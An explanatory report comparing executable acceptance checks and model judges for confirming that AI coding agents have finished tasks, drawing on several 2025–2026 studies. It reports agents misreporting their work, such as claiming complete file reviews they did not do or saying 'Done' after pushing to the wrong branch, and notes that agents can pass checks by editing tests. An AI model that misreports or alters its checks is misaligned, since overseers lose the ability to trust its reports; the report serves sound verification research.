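# Executable Checks and Model Judgment in Confirming That an AI Agent Has Finished Its Task

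## What it means to confirm that an agent's task is done

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. Given a goal, it calls tools such as a file editor or a command line, reads the results, and continues until something ends the loop. The harness is the software that runs the tool calls and starts or stops each turn. In the simplest design, the model ends the loop by declaring the work finished. Afoud and Wu (2026) object to this design in *VReAct* because the same model picks the strategy, carries out each step and judges the result, and nothing outside the loop can reject its output.

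The difficulty grows when several agents share a job. Suppose the owner of an online shop tells a lead agent, "Let customers download their past orders as a spreadsheet." The lead splits the request into three subtasks. One agent writes the server code that collects a customer's orders and produces the file, a second adds the download button to the account page, and a third writes tests. *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic to running several copies of its coding agent at once, recommends a similar division, with frontend, backend and tests each under a different agent. In that setup, each agent starts with its own instructions and without the lead's conversation history.

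Each of the three agents now reports that it has finished. Such a statement by the agent that did the work is called a self-report. The lead combines the three sets of changes into one version of the shop's software, the merged result, and every entry on the shared task list reads "completed". Nobody has yet clicked the button, so someone or something still has to determine whether the shop owner has what she asked for. Anthropic warns in its guide that the lead may declare the team finished before all the tasks are complete. The guide also describes a hook, a script that the harness runs whenever an agent tries to mark a task as completed. The hook can block the change and send feedback. The open question is what this script should do.

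### Checks that run the product

An acceptance check is a program that runs on the merged result, returns pass or fail, and determines whether the task counts as done. It could run the software, but acceptance checks can differ greatly in how much they test.

The narrowest check is the build, which turns the source code into something that can start. In the shop's case, it might catch a call to a function that does not exist. A unit check tests one part on its own, for example by giving the server code an invented customer with three orders and confirming that the file has three rows. An integration test runs several parts together, for example by sending the server the same request the button sends and confirming that a usable file comes back. An end-to-end run uses the finished product as its user would, from input to final output. A person, or a script driving a browser, logs in as a customer,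 clicks the button, opens the file and looks at the orders in it.

Software testers have long used a similar series of levels. ASTQB's *2.2 Test Levels and Test Types* lists the five in the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) syllabus in order: component, component integration, system, system integration and acceptance testing. An end-to-end run corresponds roughly to system testing. According to ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), business representatives usually carry out acceptance testing. This report uses "acceptance check" more narrowly, for a program whose result determines whether the task is done.

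Confirming a task requires both narrow and wide checks. A unit check can try fifty unusual inputs in a second, while an end-to-end run follows one path through the product but can catch failures that appear only when the parts are combined. Afoud and Wu also argue for keeping the levels separate because this helps locate faults. They borrow the V-model from software engineering, which pairs each stage of design with a test of matching scope. Unit checks test single steps, integration checks test how the work was split, and acceptance checks test the result against the original request. The level at which a check fails then points to the stage that introduced the fault. Their pilot left out the integration level because its question-answering tasks assembled nothing that an integration check could inspect.

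### Models that judge

The script could also ask a language model, called a model judge, whether the goal has been met. Model judges come in two forms, which differ in the evidence they can access.

A transcript judge reads only the record of the agent's work. Anthropic's `/goal` command for Claude Code works this way. The user types a completion condition, and after each turn the harness sends that condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model. The model returns one of three verdicts with a short reason: met, not yet met, or impossible. After "not yet met", the agent starts another turn with the reason as guidance. The judge is a fresh model, separate from the one doing the work, but it runs no commands and opens no files. Anthropic therefore advises users to write conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate, such as a test command that exits without error. The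 agent runs the tests and the judge reads the printed result, so if the agent ran the wrong tests, the judge can notice only from the transcript. OpenAI similarly advises users setting goals in Codex, its coding agent, to name one stopping condition and define the commands or artifacts that prove progress.

The record of an agent's work can differ from what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, using a flight-booking agent as an example. The agent's last message may be "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

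A tool-using judge runs commands and inspects files or data before it answers. For the shop, it could log in as a test customer, download the file and compare the rows with the orders table. Anthropic mentions a company, Bolt AI, whose evaluation system uses browser agents to test the apps that its agent builds. This kind of judge is close to an end-to-end run because both use the product, but an end-to-end run reaches its verdict through a fixed comparison written in advance, while the judge's verdict comes from a model's interpretation of what it found.

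### Where the right answer comes from

A check needs some source for what the right behaviour would have been. Testers call the part of a test that decides whether an output is correct the oracle, and the difficulty of obtaining a reliable one is the test oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains it with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. For 1900, the function returns "false". To judge that correct, the oracle needs the rule that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. This oracle is easy to write because the calendar rule is public, but most programs have no such rule to look up.

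The shop owner's nine-word request leaves open whether "past orders" includes cancelled ones, whether refunds appear as negative amounts, which time zone fixes the date of an order placed near midnight, and which file format counts as a spreadsheet. Whoever writes the check must answer these questions, and the answers become the standard that the merged result has to meet. Anthropic observes that two engineers reading the same initial specification could disagree on how to handle edge cases. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a software system has one true oracle, because different engineers or users may have different oracles.

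*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), the standard survey of the subject, defines a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, but notes that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. Testers instead use partial substitutes, such as a formal specification, an earlier version of the program, a relation that must hold between two runs, or the fact that the program crashed. Where none of these is adequate, Barr and colleagues write, the last source is a person who knows the informal expectations that no document records. Written coding tasks can also omit necessary details. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites an inspection of 300 tasks built from real bug reports, in which 10% of the reports lacked information a solver needed, such as a name or an exact string. The inspection looked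 for fairly concrete omissions, so it probably understates how much a typical request leaves the reader to infer.

A check can also follow its written requirements perfectly and still miss the goal. ISTQB calls this the absence-of-defects fallacy. A team can test every specified requirement and fix every defect it finds, yet deliver a system that does not meet its users' needs.

Mughal and Bilal separate the mechanism of a verdict (a program compares values, or a model gives an opinion) from the source of its authority, meaning whatever one would point to if someone challenged the verdict. The same source can be checked by several mechanisms, and the same mechanism can serve several sources. A model judge may rely on a detailed specification, and an executable test may encode only a model's guess. Of the 83 studies in their review, 42 describe oracles that reach a verdict with no external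 specification. Their ranking of sources by trustworthiness is a conceptual argument without measured error rates, but the distinction doesn't depend on such measurements. If the third agent in the shop example wrote its tests by reading the first agent's code, the tests would give repeatable results without confirming that the code does what the task required.

### Stopping checks and benchmark scores

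Agent benchmarks resemble acceptance checks but serve a different purpose. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent works on a real GitHub issue in a repository, and researchers run hidden tests after it stops to score its performance. According to Anthropic, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking existing ones. A stopping check runs during the work, when the agent or its harness must decide whether to stop or continue, and it has to work without hidden tests, since nobody has them for a feature such as a shop's download button.

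Most of the evidence on how far to trust a check comes from benchmarks, where researchers can compare a verdict with the results of hidden tests. Applying that evidence to stopping checks takes some care. The audit by Wu and colleagues centers on the distinction between checks visible during the work and evidence reserved for the final assessment. When an agent revises its code in response to a test, that test has helped to select the result and no longer counts as unseen validation. A pass on a stopping check therefore means that the agent has found something the check accepts, possibly after many attempts. Hidden tests have gaps too, so "correct" in a benchmark study usually means "passes the hidden tests".

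### False accepts and false rejects

A check of either kind can produce a false accept, by passing a wrong or incomplete result, or a false reject, by failing a correct one. Anthropic gives an example of false rejects from the benchmark Terminal-Bench, where some tasks required a script without specifying its location, but the tests checked for it at one particular path. Wu and colleagues give an example of false accepts from an early evaluation of automatic repair on PHP, a programming language, in which the newly patched PHP interpreter was used in judging its own tests.

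Barr and colleagues have formal names for freedom from each error. A sound oracle accepts only right behaviour, a complete one accepts all of it, and in general no oracle can be both. What matters to someone who receives work marked "done" is how often that mark is right, which depends on three quantities. Let p be the share of results that are correct before any check, a the share of correct results that the check accepts, and b the share of wrong results that it accepts. The chance that an accepted result is correct is then

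p·a / (p·a + (1−p)·b)

In a hypothetical example, an agent's results are correct 60% of the time (p = 0.6), and a check accepts 95% of correct results (a = 0.95) and 20% of wrong ones (b = 0.20). Of 1,000 results, the check accepts 570 of the 600 correct ones and 80 of the 400 wrong ones, so about 88% of accepted results are correct. Cutting b to 0.05 reduces the wrong results accepted to 20 and raises that share to about 97%. Raising a to 1.0 while b stays at 0.20 leaves it at about 88%. False accepts therefore matter most for trusting that an accepted task is done, while false rejects lead to delay and rework.

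The share of accepted results that are correct also depends on the agent's skill, p. With the first check unchanged and a weaker agent at p = 0.3, only about 67% of accepted results are correct, so a share measured with one agent does not carry over to another. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment that used generated tests to filter candidate bug fixes. By the benchmark's tests, 47.8% of the fixes the filter accepted were correct, and the filter kept only 20% of the correct candidates, so a = 0.20. This is consistent with b near 5% if a fifth of the candidates were correct, and with b near 22% if half were.

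Stopping checks also run repeatedly. If the agent makes a fresh, independent attempt after each rejection until one passes, every task ends in acceptance. With p = 0.6, a = 0.95 and b = 0.20 as before, correct deliveries rise from 57% of tasks to about 88%, and false accepts rise from 8% to about 12%. Real attempts are not independent, because the agent sees why the last one failed and can use that to find a better solution or merely one that passes the check. Afoud and Wu limit the number of rejections at each level of checking, after which the agent must abstain and name the level that rejected its work.

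### The two positions

Advocates of executable checks hold that a task is done when the merged result, built and used as its user would use it, does what the goal requires. Running the result gives evidence about the product that doesn't depend on what the agents wrote about their work, and anyone can easily repeat the run. If a check is incomplete, they would write a better one.

Advocates of model judgment argue that no set of tests covers the whole goal, so someone has to compare the result with the full request. A model can do this for work that has no pass-or-fail test, and it can recognise a valid solution that a test's author did not foresee.

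## The case for running the merged result

Advocates of executable checks begin by distinguishing between describing software and testing it. When the lead agent reports that the shop's download button works, it is describing the merged result. A program can test that result by clicking the button and comparing the downloaded file with the customer's orders.

Advocates of running the merged result also value a verdict that others can repeat, since two people who disagree about an agent's summary have no command to run that would settle it. Some tests aren't repeatable because they depend on the clock or a network service, and may pass on one run and fail on the next. A faulty check can also make the same mistake every time, so a repeatable verdict is easy to audit but may still be wrong.

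Their third argument is that an agent can't pass an executable check just by sounding confident. The check returns an exit code, a number that is zero for success by convention, and the agent's wording doesn't change it. A transcript judge, such as the one behind Claude Code's `/goal` command, has to read the agent's own words. An agent can still get an undeserved pass by altering the check, so advocates care about who can edit it.

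### An acceptance gate, step by step

An acceptance gate is an acceptance check made of several steps that run in order. If any step fails, the task does not count as done. For the shop's order download, the gate could work as follows.

The gate first downloads the merged version into an empty directory, which programmers call a clean checkout. It fetches the exact commit, or saved version of the code, that the lead proposes to deliver. The agents worked in directories that still held everything they had created. If the first agent wrote a helper file for formatting dates and never saved it to the shared history, code that uses the file works in that agent's directory but fails in the clean checkout.

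The next check is the build, because a complete set of files can still fail to start. For example, an agent may have used a new spreadsheet library and left it off the list of packages that the shop installs. What else the build catches depends on the programming language. Some compilers reject a call to a function that another agent has renamed, while in many web languages the error appears only when the call runs.

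A successful build doesn't show that the shop works correctly, so the gate then runs the whole existing test suite, which earlier developers wrote for logins, payments and refunds. Suppose the server agent changed the shared price-formatting function because the spreadsheet needed plain numbers, and invoices lost their currency symbols. Nobody working on the download had a reason to open an invoice, and running only the tests near the edited files would probably miss the missing symbols.

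The existing suite would also pass if the three agents had done nothing, because it has no tests for the new feature. The gate therefore needs tests for the new behaviour, for example that a cancelled order appears in the file with the right status. It helps to run these tests on the version from before the change too, where they should fail. A new test that passes on both versions gives no evidence that the agents added anything.

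Those tests may call the server code directly, with made-up customer data, and all pass even though the button on the account page sends its request to the wrong address. The end-to-end run catches this because it has to press the real button to get a file. It runs last because it is slow.

The gate runs each step as a command and stores the command's exit code, the end of its output, and the commit's identifier. If an agent makes even a small fix after the run, the stored pass applies only to the earlier commit, and the gate has to run again.

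When a step fails, the harness sends the failing command and its output to the agent, which tries again. The gate then restarts from the clean checkout, since a repair for one test can break the build or another test. The harness also has to determine whether the fault is in the code or in the gate. If the test database is offline, asking the agent to fix its code wastes an attempt and may lead it to change code that was working.

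### A check the worker cannot write to

An agent that is told a test failed can repair the code or edit the test. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, describe a harness designed to prevent the agent from editing the test. Its basic unit consists of a worker that attempts the task, a gate that checks the files the worker leaves behind, and a budget that limits the attempts. Before the run, the person who sets up the loop lists the files that the worker may not write, including the gate's code, its reference data, and any settings that determine which tests run.

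Bhardwaj and colleagues call the gate independent when it is a separate object from the worker, does not receive the worker's transcript, and has its code among the protected files. A common arrangement keeps a validation script in the same repository as the work, which meets only the first condition. Whoever changes the product can change the script in the same commit, and the script often takes the worker's summary as input.

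For the shop, this means protecting the existing test suite and the end-to-end script before the agents start. The third agent's new tests are harder to protect, because an agent that writes a test can also rewrite it. Locking the old tests also has a drawback, because if the shop owner asks for a change that makes one obsolete, the suite will reject correct work until a person updates it.

After each attempt by the worker, the harness scans the workspace for changes to protected files. It also looks for new configuration files that would redirect the test runner, which can produce a pass without touching the gate's code. If it finds tampering, it stops before the gate runs. Otherwise the gate returns one of three verdicts, and the harness logs a receipt with the command, exit code and closing output. A PASS ends the loop as done. After a REJECT, the worker tries again until the budget runs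 out or the work stops progressing.

The third verdict, INCAPACITY, means that the gate could not judge the work, and it ends the run with an error. A gate may return it only if the worker does not own the faulty file. If the worker's spreadsheet is unreadable, the gate must still judge the work, normally by rejecting it, because the worker can fix the file. If the protected list of expected orders is unreadable, the worker cannot fix it, so the gate may return INCAPACITY. Bhardwaj and colleagues adopted this rule after finding that 24 of their own checkers reported an empty or malformed product as an inability to judge, which stopped the run when the worker could have tried again.

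Several loops can form a graph in which one starts after others finish. The main theorem is that if a graph reports DONE, its log contains a PASS receipt for every loop in it. The proof relies on the fact that only one line of the procedure can return DONE. That line's condition reads the gate's verdict, and the harness writes the receipt in the line before it. No condition reads the worker's transcript, so a worker's claim to have finished cannot affect the outcome. Anyone with the run's files can check the receipts afterwards without repeating the run. Each receipt contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the one before it, so later edits to an earlier receipt can be detected. No later receipt contains the last one's hash, so someone must keep a copy of that hash elsewhere.

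The theorem covers only the loops in the graph. A graph with one loop for each of the shop's three subtasks could report DONE even if nobody had run the merged shop. Confirming the whole task requires another loop whose gate runs the merged result.

That final loop may fail because of an agent that finished long before. The design allows for this with repair rounds, in which the harness reopens an earlier loop and everything that depends on it. If R is the limit on repair rounds and loop v may make m_v attempts, the whole run can use at most

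(R + 1) × (m_1 + m_2 + … + m_n)

attempts. With four loops of five attempts each and two repair rounds, the ceiling is 60. The limit R has to cover the whole run, because with a separate limit for each loop, Bhardwaj and colleagues argue, two loops could keep reopening each other forever. The bound guarantees that the run stops, and a run that stops without success still satisfies it.

### How often the gate itself is wrong

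The theorem establishes that a gate returned PASS, but the work can still be wrong if the gate is poor. In one of the catalogue's 69 ready-made loops, a worker had to repair accounts. The gate required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty file meets both conditions, so a worker that deleted all the transactions would have passed on its first attempt. The worker's instructions forbade deleting rows, but no check enforced this.

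Bhardwaj and colleagues call a gate vacuous when the absence of the thing it should examine satisfies it. Another gate, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched only for citations to law reporters on its own list, so it never examined a fabricated case in an unlisted reporter. Each line of these gates is reasonable on its own, which helps explain how they passed review. The remedy for the accounts was to record the original transaction identifiers and check that all of them are still there.

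One study measured how often gates accept bad work by deliberately damaging products that a gate had accepted. Mechanical edits, made without using the gate's code, produced 171 damaged versions. Five AI agents wrote another 38 after seeing the accepted product and a description of the loop's purpose, but not the gate. Each edit's intended effect determined its label in advance, so the gate's response could not influence which versions counted as defective.

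This testing exposed 47 defects in gates that had already shipped. In 34 cases a gate accepted defective work, and in 14 of those it still did so after a partial fix. Two gates rejected good work, and 11 reported a rejection as an inability to judge. After repairs, the gates accepted none of the 209 damaged versions, which puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the false-accept rate at 1.8%. They also accepted all 62 products with harmless edits, so they were not simply rejecting everything.

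However, the same 209 versions had guided the repairs. When Bhardwaj and colleagues froze the gates and applied a new family of edits, the false-accept rate was 23.3%. In the earlier hypothetical example, where 60% of results are correct and the check accepts 95% of those, about 99% of accepted results would be correct at a false-accept rate of 1.8%, but only about 86% at 23.3%. Deliberate damage may differ from the mistakes that agents make, so neither figure predicts how reliable a gate will be in use. The comparison does show why a team needs to test its gate on defects that were not used to improve it. The evidence also comes from one group, which tested its own harness and did not compare it with another framework.

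### Why the agent's own report is not enough

Some harnesses have no independent check that a task is finished. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite one that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published in August 2026. Its documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator for later. How much this matters depends on how often agents misreport their work.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied logs of 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done, and a second pass to remove unsupported ones. Of the 16,118 that remained, 22.58% involved an agent misreporting its own work. These episodes became less frequent over time, but the share involving misreporting grew. The figures cover only problems that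 a developer noticed and raised, so they don't measure how often an agent's report is wrong.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, drew a random sample from one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues had used, and kept 435 reports, one per session. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%). One minor claim was enough for a report to count, so the figure is not the share of reports that falsely claimed completion. The developers had chosen to publish their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies.

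A separate set contains 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 235 of these (69.3%), the agent had overstated its success. Handling a challenged report took a median of three further user turns, and some cases took far more.

In one case an agent had to update a pull request, a proposal to merge one branch of code into another. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request followed a branch in the contributor's own copy. Rerunning the tests in the agent's directory would have confirmed the report, because they had passed there. A gate that began with a clean checkout of the pull request would have found the old code.

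Other cases correspond to later steps of the gate. One agent pushed a fix and reported production as "deployed and healthy", but the health result was for an older commit and the old process was still running. Storing each result with its commit exposes that mismatch. Another agent tested a plugin's startup against a mock client, which stood in for the program that would load it. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt, and it probably would have hung in an end-to-end run too.

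These sessions don't show whether the agents misreported because the work was too hard for them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work that was long but feasible. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent reviews a set of files, for example to audit security or check mathematical proofs. All the files in a task fit in each model's context window. Twelve models ran each task 20 times, except for one model that refused three tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs.

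A program searched the tool output for lines that appear in only one file, and counted a file as read if at least one such line reached the agent. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. A language model then compared the final report with the coverage record. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the report explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of incomplete runs. The rate ranged from 59.0% to 96.2% across models.

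In a further 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts for part of the job. Requiring them increased the share of runs that covered every file. But among the reviews that remained incomplete, the share that were misleading rose for the Claude models and stayed near 100% for the GPT models. A lead agent that combines its helpers' summaries may therefore pass on a false account of the whole job, even when more of the work gets done.

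Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted their gaps missed even more, 76.8%, but their users at least knew that the review was unfinished. The scenarios were few and deliberately demanding, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates should not be read as typical of all agent work.

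*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' decisions to stop. It tested 17 models on 46 long command-line tasks, most with a limit of about 90 minutes. After each run, a fixed program scored the files and outputs from 0 to 1, largely with checks hidden from the agent. The agent could see a few checks of file formats and simple examples. A run counted as solved if it scored 0.95 or above.

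Of the 660 unsolved runs whose endings were classified, 79% ran out of time, and in 124 the agent stopped on its own. Fourteen of those 124 were labeled "false finishes" because the agent had earned at least 0.75 and stopped just short of a solution. One agent stopped at 0.92, and seven models stopped between 0.80 and 0.87 on the same legal task, each with about 20 minutes left. Since that task produced half the false finishes, its hidden requirements may have been unusually easy to overlook. False finishes made up only about 2% of the unsolved runs, so running out of time was a much larger problem. For the runs that did stop early, a stopping check with wider coverage than the public one could have prompted the agent to keep working while it still had time.

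### What executable checks require

These studies are strong evidence against treating the worker's own report as confirmation. They do not show that a program is better than a separate model that inspects the work, since either could have noticed that the pull request was missing a commit. The case for running the merged result also depends on having suitable checks.

First, someone has to write the tests. For their 46 tasks, Li and colleagues needed reference solutions, hidden checks with harder inputs, and proof that each reference solution earned full marks. They generated 120 candidate tasks to get those 46. A shop owner who wants a download button will not pay for comparable work. If the agents write the missing tests, a passing result depends partly on how they interpreted the request.

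The checks also have to be able to run. An end-to-end test of a payment may move real money, and a test of a mass email may reach real customers, so teams use stand-ins for the outside services. A stand-in can be more permissive than the real thing. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe an installer whose test used a fake version of Python that accepted every installation, so the test passed even though many real systems refused the installation.

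Finally, the checks have to match the goal. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that many requirements that seem to need judgment can become conditions a program can compute. Their gate for a measurable objective checks for a numeric target, a unit and a deadline. Their gate for readable prose requires an average of at most 25 words per sentence, which they concede is only a proxy. They think people should exercise judgment once, when they write the condition, because others can then audit it. The gate for objectives works well, but a page of short, meaningless sentences would pass the one for readability.

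File reviews are also hard to verify with a program. A program can confirm that an agent opened every file, but in OverclaimBench the agents that did so still missed about a third of the planted defects, and 17.8% of those runs covered less than half of the lines. A check that every file was opened would have passed all of these runs. It was also hard to use a fixed comparison to decide whether a report had identified a planted defect, because agents could describe the same problem in different words. Smyth and colleagues used a language model for that judgment.

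## The case for asking a model

Advocates of model judgment hold that many goals need a reader to check them, such as whether a report identifies a defect. The shop owner may want a download that her accountant finds easy to use, or help text that customers understand without phoning. No program checks for either condition, but a reader can usually tell quickly whether it is met.

Even where tests exist, they cover only part of what the owner wants. The shop's tests may confirm that the file has the right rows even though an agent has also rewritten the refund code for no reason. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, argue that success in real use also depends on whether a change is easy to review and maintain and whether it reduces the user's work. Their list of 24 warning signs in an agent's session includes misunderstanding the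 user's intent, making unrequested changes and taking risky actions without permission. A test of the finished product records none of these, and a project's maintainers may reject a patch (a set of code edits) that passes every test.

Sometimes nobody can run the product. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that many private, enterprise and legacy codebases lack a full test suite or a reproducible environment. Setting these up means installing the right dependencies, finding the relevant tests, and writing scripts to run them and read the results. Automated tools manage this for only a limited share of projects. Most of the saving from a model judge comes from skipping this setup. Once the environment exists, running the tests can be faster, as in one of the paper's experiments, where the model judge took longer than the tests, at about three minutes per attempt.

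Advocates also value a model's ability to judge the work against the user's own wording rather than a test author's interpretation of it. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) complain that tests taken from real GitHub projects are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue. They also object that a pass or fail result cannot distinguish a near miss from a useless attempt, whereas a model can return a graded score.

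### Reading the record of the work

The transcript judge behind Claude Code's `/goal` command is the simplest of the designs that follow. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, after each turn a model, Claude Haiku by default, judges whether the user's condition has been met. A verdict of "met" or "impossible" ends the goal, but the harness records "impossible" as a failure. If the agent keeps replying to the judge for several turns without using a tool, the harness stops the loop and returns control to the user.

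The harness does not call the judge while a subagent or background command is still running. If the shop's lead had started its helpers as subagents, the judge would not have ruled on the download while one of them was still writing the button. However, the judge receives only the lead's conversation, which may contain little more than each helper's summary.

Since this judge sees only what the agent has printed, Anthropic recommends conditions that name one measurable end state, how to prove it, and anything that must not change. For the shop, the condition could be that a script comparing the downloaded file with the orders table exits with code zero, and that no existing test file has changed. This is largely an executable check whose result a model reads. A script could check the exit code just as well, and Claude Code lets users run one after every turn.

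The model adds more when the evidence is text. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent has to write a changelog with an entry for every pull request merged that week. A program could count the entries, but a model can also assess whether each entry describes the right change, provided the agent has printed both the entries and the changes.

Anthropic's guide gives no accuracy figures for this judge. The judge would probably miss some of the false reports described earlier. For example, when an agent tested a plugin against a mock client, the transcript showed a passing test, so the judge would have had to question the mock to catch the false report. It is more likely to catch a false claim to have reviewed every file, because the transcript shows which files the agent opened.

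### Scoring attempts with a trained model

Shum and colleagues trained SWE-RM, a model with 30 billion parameters, specifically to judge coding agents. It reads the full record of an attempt, including the patch, and answers YES or NO. Its score, between 0 and 1, is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. For training data, the researchers collected attempts by Qwen3-Coder and Claude models at several sets of coding tasks and labeled each attempt by running the task's tests. SWE-RM learned to predict those labels without running anything.

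SWE-RM was evaluated on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent attempted each task 32 times, SWE-RM picked the attempt with the highest score, and hidden tests determined whether that attempt was correct. With the smaller of two Qwen3-Coder agents, a single attempt solved 51.6% of tasks and SWE-RM's picks solved 62.0%. With the larger agent, a single attempt solved 67.0% and SWE-RM's picks solved 74.6%. The better of two methods that choose an attempt by running model-written tests solved 54.6% with the smaller agent and 67.6% with the larger.

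Long transcripts are a practical obstacle for any judge that reads them. When Shum and colleagues limited the judge to 32,000 tokens (pieces of text), it could score only 12.5% of attempts. With 256,000 tokens it could score all of them, and the share of tasks solved rose from 67.4% to 74.4%. A job split among several agents may produce a much longer transcript.

Picking the best of 32 attempts is also a different problem from deciding whether one attempt is finished. A judge can pick well if the best attempt gets the highest score, even when its scores are otherwise unreliable, but a stopping check needs a threshold that separates finished from unfinished work. Two early versions of Shum and colleagues' judge improved selection almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. One of them often gave correct attempts low scores and wrong attempts high ones, so no threshold would have worked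 well.

AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random correct attempt above a random wrong one, is a better measure for this purpose. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The final SWE-RM scored 0.78 on attempts by the smaller Qwen3-Coder agent and 0.77 on those by the larger one. When Shum and colleagues trained an agent using only SWE-RM's scores as feedback, it improved quickly at first but converged less well later. They attribute this to errors in scores that no test had verified.

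Zeng and colleagues trained a smaller, nine-billion-parameter judge that also explores the code. It writes two to four questions about a patch, such as whether the change could break another part of the project. Helper agents answer them with read-only search commands, and the judge then gives its verdict. Its AUC was 0.81 on attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and 0.72 on a second, multilingual benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without further training, scored 0.76 and 0.60. The trained judge still scored 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified without the questions and searches, so they added only about 0.03.

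### Tracing the code in a fixed format

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, used an existing model and changed how it had to argue. Their judge receives two patches for the same bug and must decide whether the project's tests would give the same results for both. If one patch is a known correct fix, deciding this also means judging whether the other is correct. The judge can search the project and run small scripts to check how Python behaves, but it cannot run the project's own code.

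The prompt contains a template that the judge has to fill in. The judge first states what each patch changes. For each test, it then traces the code that the test runs and predicts whether the test passes under each patch. If the predictions differ between patches, it must name a test that distinguishes them and cite the code responsible. The conclusion has to follow from these predictions.

One pair of patches to Django, a Python framework for building websites, was meant to print two-digit years correctly for dates before the year 1000. One patch called a function named `format` and the other used arithmetic. Without the template, the judge assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function and concluded that both patches print "76" for the year 476. With the template, it had to trace the call and found that the same file defines its own `format`, which expects a date, not a number, so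 the patch that used it would crash.

Ugare and Chandra first tested the method on 170 pairs of patches that they had chosen to be difficult, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. It answered 78.2% correctly with a plain prompt and 88.8% with the template, but the template took almost three times as many steps. Most of the improvement came on equivalent pairs, where the reported percentages imply that wrong verdicts fell from 22 to 7 out of 100. On pairs that were not equivalent, they fell only from 15 to 12 out of 70. When only one patch in such a pair works, calling the two equivalent amounts to a false accept. The template therefore helped least with the error that matters most to someone relying on an agent's claim that it has finished.

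They also took 200 patches written by a different agent, half of them correct, and had the judge compare each with the known correct fix. Opus 4.5 agreed with the real test results on 93.0% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 91.5%. When the models saw only the problem and the patches and answered in a single call, they reached 86.0% and 80.0%. The benchmark tasks and their fixes may have appeared in the models' training data, which Ugare and Chandra acknowledge could inflate the absolute figures.

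They found three main kinds of error among the remaining mistakes of Opus 4.5:

- It assumed what a function does without tracing it completely, despite the instructions.
- It guessed the behaviour of an outside library from a function's name because the source code was not available.
- It found a real difference between the patches and wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests.

Running the tests would have avoided all three. A detailed argument can also be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. In a separate set of questions about code, the judge carefully traced five functions but missed that later code already handled the problem it had found.

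### A checklist written for the project

In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) use one model to write the grading criteria and another to apply them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the project as it was before the fix, then writes a rubric, a list of specific criteria for a good patch. It can read the code and existing tests, but not the hidden tests or the reference fix. GPT-5 grades each patch against the rubric without seeing the agent's transcript, so the agent cannot influence the grade by describing its work favourably.

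The criteria cover whether the edits are small and in the right place, whether the patch meets the request, whether the agent left existing tests intact, and whether the code should run as intended. Each criterion i has a weight w_i from 1 to 3, and the grader gives it a score s_i of 0 or 1. The patch's overall score is

(w_1·s_1 + … + w_n·s_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n)

For the shop, one criterion might be that cancelled orders appear with their status (weight 3), another that the button works from the account page (weight 3), and a third that the code reuses the shop's date formatter (weight 1). A patch that failed only the last would score 6/7, or about 0.86.

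Raghavendra and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified with 16 attempts per task from each of two coding models. The table shows how often the chosen attempt passed the hidden tests.

| How the attempt was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 asked directly whether the patch is correct | 37.1% | 50.2% |
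| Rubric by Sonnet 4.5, graded by GPT-5 | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric also cost less than the generated tests, about $0.29 per task against $0.52, including the grading of all 16 attempts. When Sonnet 4.5 wrote criteria from the problem description alone, without exploring the project, the share of tasks solved fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder. When GPT-5 graded 100 of Sonnet's criteria five times each, it gave inconsistent answers on only two of them.

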